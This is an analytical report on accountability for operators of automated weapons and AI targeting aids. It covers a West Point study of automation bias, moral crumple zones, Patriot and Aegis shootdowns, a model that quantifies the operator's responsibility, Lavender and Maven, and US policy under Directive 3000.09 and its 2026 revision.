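The simulator also gave every participant instruments that were always right, and the experimenters told them so. More careful students could catch the aid's mistakes by looking at another part of the screen. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no working IFF check and no proper link to its headquarters. Accountability might have made that crew more anxious to check the label on the screen, but they had no reliable instrument to check it against.

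## An experiment on training with West Point cadets

A person can answer for a decision and still lack the skill to make it well. If training supplies that skill, trained people should reject a machine's wrong advice more often than untrained people. Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin looked for this difference in *What is Human in Judgment?* by comparing 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less often, but the study can't show that their training was the reason.

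### Ten aircraft and an adviser

The cadets took the survey in May 2025. All were enrolled in an international relations course that every cadet must take. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey and earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. The public sample came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

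Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, they had no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right. They then did ten timed rounds, with either ten or seven seconds for each aircraft. The first five timed rounds were easier because the picture always showed enough to determine the answer. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

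After each answer, participants usually received advice from a "team member", which the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey also said this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers randomised the type of adviser, its description and whether its advice was right, so an adviser described as extensively tested was about as likely to be wrong as one described as still in testing, though participants did not know this.

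### What the cadets did differently

The paper calculates its results over several different sets of rounds, which the second column of the table gives.

| Result | Share of what | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the aircraft correctly in practice | Practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | All rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, second calculation | Not stated | 6.5% | 11.6% |
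| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice ("automation bias") | Easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error, adjusted for differences between the groups | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a right answer on AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | Easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second method of calculating switching gives rates about half as large as the first, so figures from one can't be compared with figures from the other. Under both methods, cadets changed their minds much less often than the public did.

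The adviser's level of testing also mattered more to the cadets than to the public. On the second calculation, the cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser had been extensively tested and 0.046 when it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same (0.117 and 0.114). The cadets switched at similar rates for AI and human advisers (0.065 and 0.061).

The researchers take this as a sign that cadets look for good grounds for confidence. That seems fair, since testing is normally a good reason to trust a machine. But the cadets knew about the testing only from the survey's description. Such accounts can be incomplete. The Army's training for Patriot crews, for instance, left out the errors that the Army's own tests had found. Giving weight to test results therefore protects people only to the extent that their service reports those results fully and accurately.

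The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These rates are low partly because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes toward AI and background in AI, the rates roughly doubled but the gap remained. The cadets' adjusted rate is uncertain because they made so few errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

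The comparison may understate the cadets' advantage. Only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to the wrong one, and the cadets probably started with more right answers because they were better at the task in practice.

### A doubtful measure of aversion

The researchers had also expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion, but the rates were almost identical. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

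This measure seems to have a problem. According to the paper, it counts only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the reported number of rounds is about what we would expect if it counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. Random assignment should also have made the advice correct in about half of these rounds, or roughly 800 for the public. The public's 718 cases of "aversion" would then mean that people rejected about 90 percent of the correct advice. The rate for the cadets would be nearly the same.

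A simpler explanation is that the researchers counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms. Since cadets were probably right more often before hearing the advice, this would inflate their rate of aversion more than the public's and could hide a real difference between the groups. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because the researchers counted only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

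### A little knowledge of AI

West Point teaches every cadet something about AI, so knowledge of AI is one possible explanation for the result. Data from the 2022 survey can help examine this explanation. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) covers all 9,000 adults surveyed, about 1,000 in each country. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected reliance on the AI to rise and then fall as background increased, based on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know a little about a subject to overestimate how well they understand it.

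The results followed that pattern. People with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. The rise was steepest for familiarity, which mainly reflects how much people had heard or read about AI. The chance there rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22.

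This result does not establish that short courses make soldiers trust AI more, though it is often a reason to worry that a soldier who has had one briefing might trust AI more than a soldier who has had none. Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, and the people who had read about it may have differed from the others in other ways. They also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the peak shows more reliance but not that all of it was excessive. Few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's quiz questions on AI fully correctly.

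Participants who had done poorly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among those with the least background in AI, about half of the switches the researchers examined corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were corrections.

The cadets scored 0.41 on a slightly revised version of the same scale, well above the comparable public's 0.25, which would put them past the peak. A larger share of the cadets than of the public saw many beneficial uses for AI, but slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. Among the public, the share who agreed was about 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed.

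Yet the researchers found that being a cadet significantly predicted whether people followed wrong advice, while AI background did not. They tested for a steady rise or fall in following wrong advice as AI background increased, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Still, the survey gives little direct support to the idea that lessons about AI explain the cadets' results.

### Was it the training?

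The experiment didn't train anyone, and the researchers write that they can't definitively prove that training caused the result. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) still presents the result as good news about training.

The study did not randomly assign people to military education or test cadets before their education began, so it can't show whether West Point made them careful or admitted people who already were. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and people who volunteer for a survey may be more conscientious than those who don't. Testing each class on arrival and again before graduation would help separate the effects of selection and education.

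Skill at the task is harder to rule out as an explanation. The public got 52 percent right in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice, so some of what the researchers call automation bias may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. The gap remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the larger survey, more skilled people clearly relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. A military service would want to know whether understanding of AI or skill at the task made the difference before choosing between lessons about AI and more practice at recognising aircraft.

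The surveys were also three years apart. In that time, chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, and many people have seen an AI give a confident wrong answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. They also concede that some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background come from greater exposure since 2022. Without a public sample from 2025, nobody can say how much of the gap is due to differences between soldiers and civilians and how much to changes since 2022. Nationality may matter too, because the public sample came from nine countries and the adjusted comparison does not list country among its controls, although the earlier study did allow for it.

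Neither group had to answer for its decisions. The cadets' bonus depended on finishing the survey, and nobody told them they would have to explain their choices. The experiment therefore can't show whether training works without accountability, or whether the two work better together. Still, the researchers point out that cadets expect to use such systems one day in life-or-death situations, which gives them a reason to take the task seriously. A sense of responsibility may be part of what set them apart, as it may have been for the airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation. Separating the effects of training and accountability would take at least four groups, two trained and two untrained, with one of each having to justify its answers.

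The survey also included no instructions about whose judgement should prevail. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that a military could still make mistakes if its procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Patriot crews, who were also trained soldiers, had worked under procedures of that kind.

### Studies of people already in service

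Cadets are future officers, but the Army often put junior soldiers at Patriot consoles. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with non-commissioned officers, members of other services and officers later in their careers. Two other studies have surveyed serving personnel, though on different questions.

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets for military strikes and published the results as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when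 a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are evidence against the assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine recommends. But people can trust an AI less than a human analyst and still trust both too much. Reluctance to approve a strike also may not carry over to air defence. An officer who declines to approve a strike can often wait for more information, while a crew that declines to fire at an incoming missile may not survive the delay.

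Senior American officers also describe their trust in AI as conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read varying descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a fictional war and rated how much they would trust it. On a scale from zero to one, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine, and the highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision.

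Some officers considered who would answer for mistakes. One wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI also tended to trust it more, although the statistical evidence for this was weak. Lushenko suggests that approval from politicians may help shield commanders from blame. But the survey recorded what officers said about trust, which may not match what they would do.

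## Blame for what the operator could not control

The officer in Lushenko's survey who wanted very high accuracy from strike systems with no accountable human assumed that a person at the controls can be held to account. The main objection to the operator-answers rule is that the operator may have to answer for a weapon they cannot control. A service that punishes such an operator punishes someone who could not have prevented the harm, and it has less reason to look for the people who could have.

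### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure.

Her two main cases are civilian. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but chose not to shut down the reactor.

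In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed control to pilots who were used to monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. American news outlets focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish also points to the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot could have failed.

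She finds that regulators, engineers and managers contradict themselves about automation. They consider the machine safer than the person until something goes wrong, and then they reverse that judgment. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after the second Patriot shootdown followed the same pattern.

Elish writes about how the American press and public assign blame, not about legal liability, so her cases can't show how often courts or armed forces punish operators unfairly. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Plaintiffs and journalists blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. She infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame just after a highly publicised accident.

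The operators in Elish's cases made serious mistakes. Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. The idea of a moral crumple zone works best as an objection to how much blame operators receive, since it rarely shows that they deserve none.

### Good soldiers in bad positions

Devitt (2022) applies the idea to soldiers working with AI. Armed forces often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or to "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", conscientious people whose military has put them in situations where they cannot make good decisions, and who then take the blame or blame themselves.

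In her account, people are morally to blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. Misinformed people are not to blame unless they kept themselves from finding out. By this test, the Gettysburg's new watch, which did not know about the IFF failures, has a better excuse than the ship's captain.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The US military disciplined twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, with measures including removal from command, reprimands and retraining. Devitt objects that nobody higher up took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the attack. But her own source lists a general among the twelve, so the blame extended beyond the aircraft's crew.

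A harder case for Elish's argument is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was on her phone. A year earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it had made the car's safety settings less sensitive. Elish adds that the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was controlling the car. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

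According to Devitt, the driver alone bore the legal liability. Devitt thinks it was unrealistic to expect steady attention from someone watching a car that rarely made mistakes, and decades of research on vigilance support this view. But the driver could have put the phone away. Uber made inattention likely and removed the second person who might have noticed it, which is a good reason not to blame the driver alone but does little to excuse her.

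Devitt also describes two risks when operators must answer for a system they can't control. Some may rely on the automation too much and stop feeling responsible (automation bias), while others may work around it to regain some control (algorithm aversion). She does not measure either risk.

### Control in name only

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defence has already reduced many operators to this position. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied the systems behind four sets of failures: the Vincennes shootdown, the 2003 Patriot fratricides, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020.

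Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the system can be so fast and its task so complex that the operator has no real chance to deliberate. Over the decades, designers have also moved more and more functions to the machine, so "human control" now covers less than it once did. Bode and Watts say this has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, militaries have come to treat this as normal through practice, without any government openly deciding that it should be.

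Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must understand the situation around them. They must also be able to question the machine's decisions instead of trusting it too much.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. It was cut off from its headquarters and had not been trained in false alarms. But it could still have declined to fire, which is enough to satisfy a simple requirement for a "human in the loop".

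The description fits the Vincennes less well, because Captain Rogers held fire once and his crew had identified the aircraft themselves. Bode and Watts also chose systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their four sets of failures are good evidence that control can be meaningless in particular engagements, but can't show how often it is. Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons and wrote the report in collaboration with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They are nonetheless cautious about the obvious remedy, stringent training, which they call necessary but "not a panacea".

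### Measuring the operator's share

If operators can have more or less control, it would help to know how much. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate it. They distinguish the duty that an organisation gives a person from the person's actual influence on what happens, and they measure the influence. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to a person, the formula is:

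Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome for each object, such as firing or holding fire, and Y is the system's classification of the object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. To calculate H(Z), one multiplies the probability p of each outcome by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows Y.

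The operator's share is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty about what will happen that remains once the system's classification is known. It is 0 if the classification always predicts what will happen, and 1 if it does not help predict it.

Take a system that labels half of all tracks hostile and half friendly. The operator follows the label almost every time but goes against it once in 1,000 tracks, equally often for either label. An observer who can't see the labels faces an even chance that the operator will fire, so H(Z) is one bit. For an observer who can see them, the remaining uncertainty is 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.011 bits. The operator's share is about 1 percent, although the operator had the power to refuse every shot. The same calculation for other operators gives these results:

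| How often the operator goes against the label | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 1 track in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 track in 100 | 8% |
| 1 track in 10 | 47% |
| 1 track in 2 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in using the share to assign blame. An operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets a share of 100 percent, because the share measures the operator's influence regardless of whether it does any good.

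Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simplified autonomous weapon that must tell targets from objects that resemble them. They assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the system is and has some separate information about each object. The operator's share falls below 20 percent when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the system is more than three times as good. An operator can make the final decision on every engagement and still make almost no difference to the results. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

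The operator's share rises when operators and designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a system three times as good as the operator, the share is under 10 percent if both weigh mistakes alike, but it reaches 40 to 50 percent if their thresholds for firing differ by more than a factor of ten. This suggests one way the operator-answers rule could change behaviour. A captain who dreads hitting an airliner far more than the designers did would overrule the system more often and so have more influence. Whether that is an improvement depends on who has better judged how bad each mistake is, since the captain would be overruling a machine that is better at recognising targets.

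Because the model leaves out time, it gives operators the same share in automatic and semi-automatic mode, although the mode determines what happens if a crew freezes. The model also describes an average over many decisions, so an operator who checks every label and nearly always finds it correct gets the same low share as one who approves everything without looking. A low share is a reason to look elsewhere for the cause of an accident, but it does not clear an operator who failed to check.

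### Approving targets proposed by AI

Militaries now also use AI to propose targets, which a person then approves. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Democracy Now!, which interviewed him, Lavender helped develop a "kill list" of as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

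Abraham reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or to examine the underlying intelligence. Longreads (2024) reprints the passage on the approvals, in which one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was male. Fortune (2024) describes this as a break with the past, when Israel allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

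The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It called the tool the newspaper had asked about "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful to attack.

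The two accounts conflict over what Lavender is. They conflict less over the 20 seconds, because the IDF described what its directives require but did not say how long officers took. The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* repeats claims that the human check lasted less than a minute. It suggests that the likely reasons were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts.

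In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that early reporting that operators had only seconds to approve a target was "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders had decided to require before a strike. Even if they are right about the commanders, approvals could still have been hurried, since an officer can approve targets very quickly if the required standard of proof is low. The public evidence does not establish how long a typical approval took.

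The dispute over seconds matters less for blame than it may seem, because in both accounts people senior to the approving officer had already made much of the decision. In Abraham's account, commanders told officers that they could adopt the lists, and in the cadet study's account, commanders chose the level of confidence. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems are meant to expand the number of targets. If so, an officer who checked each name slowly would have been working against the system's purpose.

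Douer and Meyer's formula can give a rough idea of such an officer's influence. Suppose a system flags two out of every 100 people in its records, and an officer rejects one in ten of those and never adds anyone. The officer's share of the influence is about 7 percent. If one counts only the flagged people, that share becomes 100 percent, because the system's label is the same for all of them and can't account for any difference in the officer's decisions. A military could use the second figure to claim that its officers decide everything, but the first describes the officer's position better because it includes how the system selects people to flag.

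An approving officer also needs independent information to check a proposal against. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More time would help an officer little if the only data available to consult were the same faulty data.

The United States has used AI for similar work on a large scale. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to select targets with 20 people and performed comparably to a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Citing the journalist Katrina Manson, they report that US Central Command relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. Information reached senior commanders in minutes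 instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets quickly.

These figures cover speed and staffing, but not how long commanders considered each target or how many they rejected, so readers cannot tell from them how much influence the commanders had. Faster delivery could even leave a commander more time to think. The hundred-fold reduction in staff is a clearer reason for concern, because it removed people who might have noticed an error.

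Unlike an air defence crew, an officer who approves strikes usually has no incoming missile to deal with. If the officer still has only seconds to judge each target, the reason is probably the military's own choices about tempo and staffing. The military therefore has a weaker excuse for rushing the officer than for rushing a Patriot crew.

### If nobody answers

Excusing operators creates a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon truly chose its own targets, neither its programmers nor the commander who sent it could fairly be held responsible for its choices, and punishing the weapon would make no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

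Supporters of the operator-answers rule can reply that an imperfect rule is better than one that holds nobody responsible. If everyone in a chain can blame the machine or someone else, nobody has much reason to be careful. The Vincennes investigation came close to this result when it excused the captain because of his adviser and the adviser because of the petty officers. Even Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold machines accountable in the same way.

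This supports making someone answer, but not necessarily the operator. Sparrow was writing about machines whose choices nobody could foresee. Patriot's mistakes were foreseeable because the Army's own tests had revealed them. The people who left them out of the training had more control over the danger than the crew did. Some proposals would therefore shift duties to commanders and developers.

The gap can also lead to the crumple zone. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) writes that blame tends to land on the nearest operator when an organisation has not made clear beforehand which role answers for what.

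A second reply is that commanders accept the role freely. A captain seeks command, receives great authority with it and knows the terms, so it isn't obviously unfair to hold the captain to them, even if they are demanding. Soldiers have long seen accepting responsibility as part of the job, and Devitt quotes Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian military theorist, on the courage commanders need to do so.

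The bargain is fair only if commanders know what they are accepting. Devitt cites Miller's argument that a responsible commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, and must restrict where and for how long it operates. A captain who does this exercises real control before any target appears, for example by choosing when Aegis may fire automatically. But nobody can knowingly accept a risk that others have concealed, such as the software faults that Eyer describes on the Gettysburg.

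The argument that operators are responsible because they freely accepted the role is also much weaker for the junior soldiers at Patriot consoles, who had little say in the mode, the software or the staffing. Even a captain who accepted the role, and so must account for an engagement, has not necessarily done anything wrong.

### Honest error and recklessness

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have a partial answer, called "just culture". An organisation with a just culture punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, so that people will report their mistakes. Operators still have to explain what they did, and the consequences they face depend on how they behaved, not only on how much harm followed.

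Devitt's definitions help separate blameworthy errors from honest mistakes. Reckless people can foresee harm and do nothing to prevent it, while negligent people fail to consider probable harm. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes, who left his IFF box pointed at the wrong place during a gunfight, seems to have made an honest mistake. The captain's adviser is a harder case, since Crist and Crowe looked at the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about his unchecked reports of a dive.

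Their disagreement shows that just culture gives the least guidance on negligence. Most cases of recklessness are easy to condemn, but negligence depends on what a person ought to have thought of, which depends heavily on training. If the Army had taught a Patriot operator that the system did not confuse aircraft with missiles, the operator can hardly be negligent for failing to consider that it might. An operator who had practised on false alarms and still ignored an obvious one could be negligent.

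The definitions also apply to institutions. "Reckless" is too strong a word for the Army's handling of Patriot's known errors, since developers did look for technical fixes. Still, the Army had far more reason than the operators to foresee the harm, and investigators who applied just culture only to the crew would miss this.

A just culture also makes sailors more likely to report near misses and faults, such as the Gettysburg's IFF failures, because they don't expect to be punished for them. Commanders can then act on the reports before anyone fires.

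Sparing operators blame so that they will report mistakes offers less to the people a weapon harms. The families of the 290 people killed on Iran Air 655 had no interest in whether American sailors felt able to report their mistakes. But a government can acknowledge a wrong without finding any sailor guilty, and the United States said it would compensate those families while its Navy was clearing the crew.

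## What governments' written rules ask of operators

Several governments have written down what they expect of people who operate automated weapons. The most detailed public rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The United States also led the drafting of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which more than fifty states have endorsed. The British Ministry of Defence's internal policy is JSP 936 (2024). At the United Nations, a group of government experts has spent years working on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. Criminal law applies alongside all of these, and operators can be imprisoned only under criminal law.

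None of them tells operators to trust the system.

| Instrument | Which rule it is closer to | Does it link accountability to training? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operator-answers, with duties for the services as well | Partly: services must certify that they have trained operators, but discipline does not depend on it | The Pentagon |
| Political Declaration | Operator-answers, in a mild form | Partly: it calls for both, and for training against automation bias | Each state, over itself |
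| JSP 936 | Operator-answers, shared with developers and managers | Partly: it requires both, as separate principles | The Ministry of Defence |
| UN expert group's text | Operator-answers, addressed to states | Barely: it mentions both | Nobody yet |
| War crimes law | Operator-answers, but only for what the person knew or intended | Indirectly: training affects what a person knew | National courts, and sometimes the International Criminal Court |

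### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known clause requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls mainly on designers, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it allows such weapons if they pass the required reviews.

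US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up this ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed since the first version in 2012 and was central to the American position at the UN. The US government has argued there that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile can't follow the same procedure as an officer planning a strike for tomorrow. But a vague standard gives operators little guidance beforehand and leaves investigators free to decide afterwards what level of judgment would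 have been appropriate.

The clause closest to the operator-answers rule covers people who authorise the use of a weapon, direct its use or operate it. All of them must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not rank these people, so the officer who chose automatic mode in the morning has the same duty of care as the sailor at the console that night. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.

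The definition of "failure" also favors operators, because it lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of a system's failure, along with software errors and jamming. An investigator who took this seriously would look beyond the operator and treat the mistake as something the service should have tried to prevent.

### Training, displays and who checks them

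Two clauses deal with training. The services must certify that they have trained operators in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that the operators can exercise judgment and take appropriate care. The services must also review the training periodically to make sure operators and commanders understand the system's limitations "under realistic operational conditions". The Army's Patriot training before 2003 would not have met that requirement, because it left out the system's known misclassifications.

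The directive also requires controls and displays to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. They must give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display that met these requirements should have warned the tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown that a ready launcher would fire by itself.

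The directive was already in force when the Gettysburg fired on two Navy jets in December 2024. If Kevin Eyer is right about the hidden software faults, the Navy did not meet the directive's requirements for displaying the system's status and training operators on its limitations. The captain had a duty of care under the same directive, and the Navy's failure would not automatically excuse him, because the directive doesn't make certified training a condition for holding an operator to account. It also doesn't require investigators to ask whether the certification was sound.

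Outside checks are weakest for the weapons with the longest record of accidents. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that the training and displays have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. However, the directive exempts from these reviews operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or fixed installations against sudden or massed attacks. Aegis in automatic mode and Patriot when it guards a base both fit that description. The directive's training and design requirements still apply to these weapons, but the service that trains the crews also certifies them.

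The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through the review, and that the 2023 version of the policy made the process clearer without imposing major new limits. The public can't check what has happened since, because the Pentagon says it can't comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, 2023).

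Software that only proposes targets may not be covered by the directive, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. An officer who approves a list of names produced by AI could therefore have a harder job than a missile operator and fewer written protections. The House of Representatives has considered requiring guidelines on such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

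### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025. President Trump ordered a new version in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, which gave the defense secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to issue an update, until 3 September. The memorandum also requires an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The department does not appear to have published a new version by late November, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public one.

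The memorandum is mostly intended to speed up the adoption of AI. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible "at every level of command" under its "Accountability" section. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. But the obligations in the "Accountability" section concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and do not settle who answers when a crew fires at the wrong aircraft. A different section orders a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations within 120 days.

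A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary about the danger a hasty rewrite posed to American and allied forces. He asked what would reduce that danger if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' use of their own judgment. Congress has also considered requiring human judgment by law. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, the House narrowly passed its defense bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran.

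A targeting doctrine that the military approved in April but did not publish shows more clearly which way the Pentagon is moving. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the doctrine, and their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says it contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For the operator, this is the move from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

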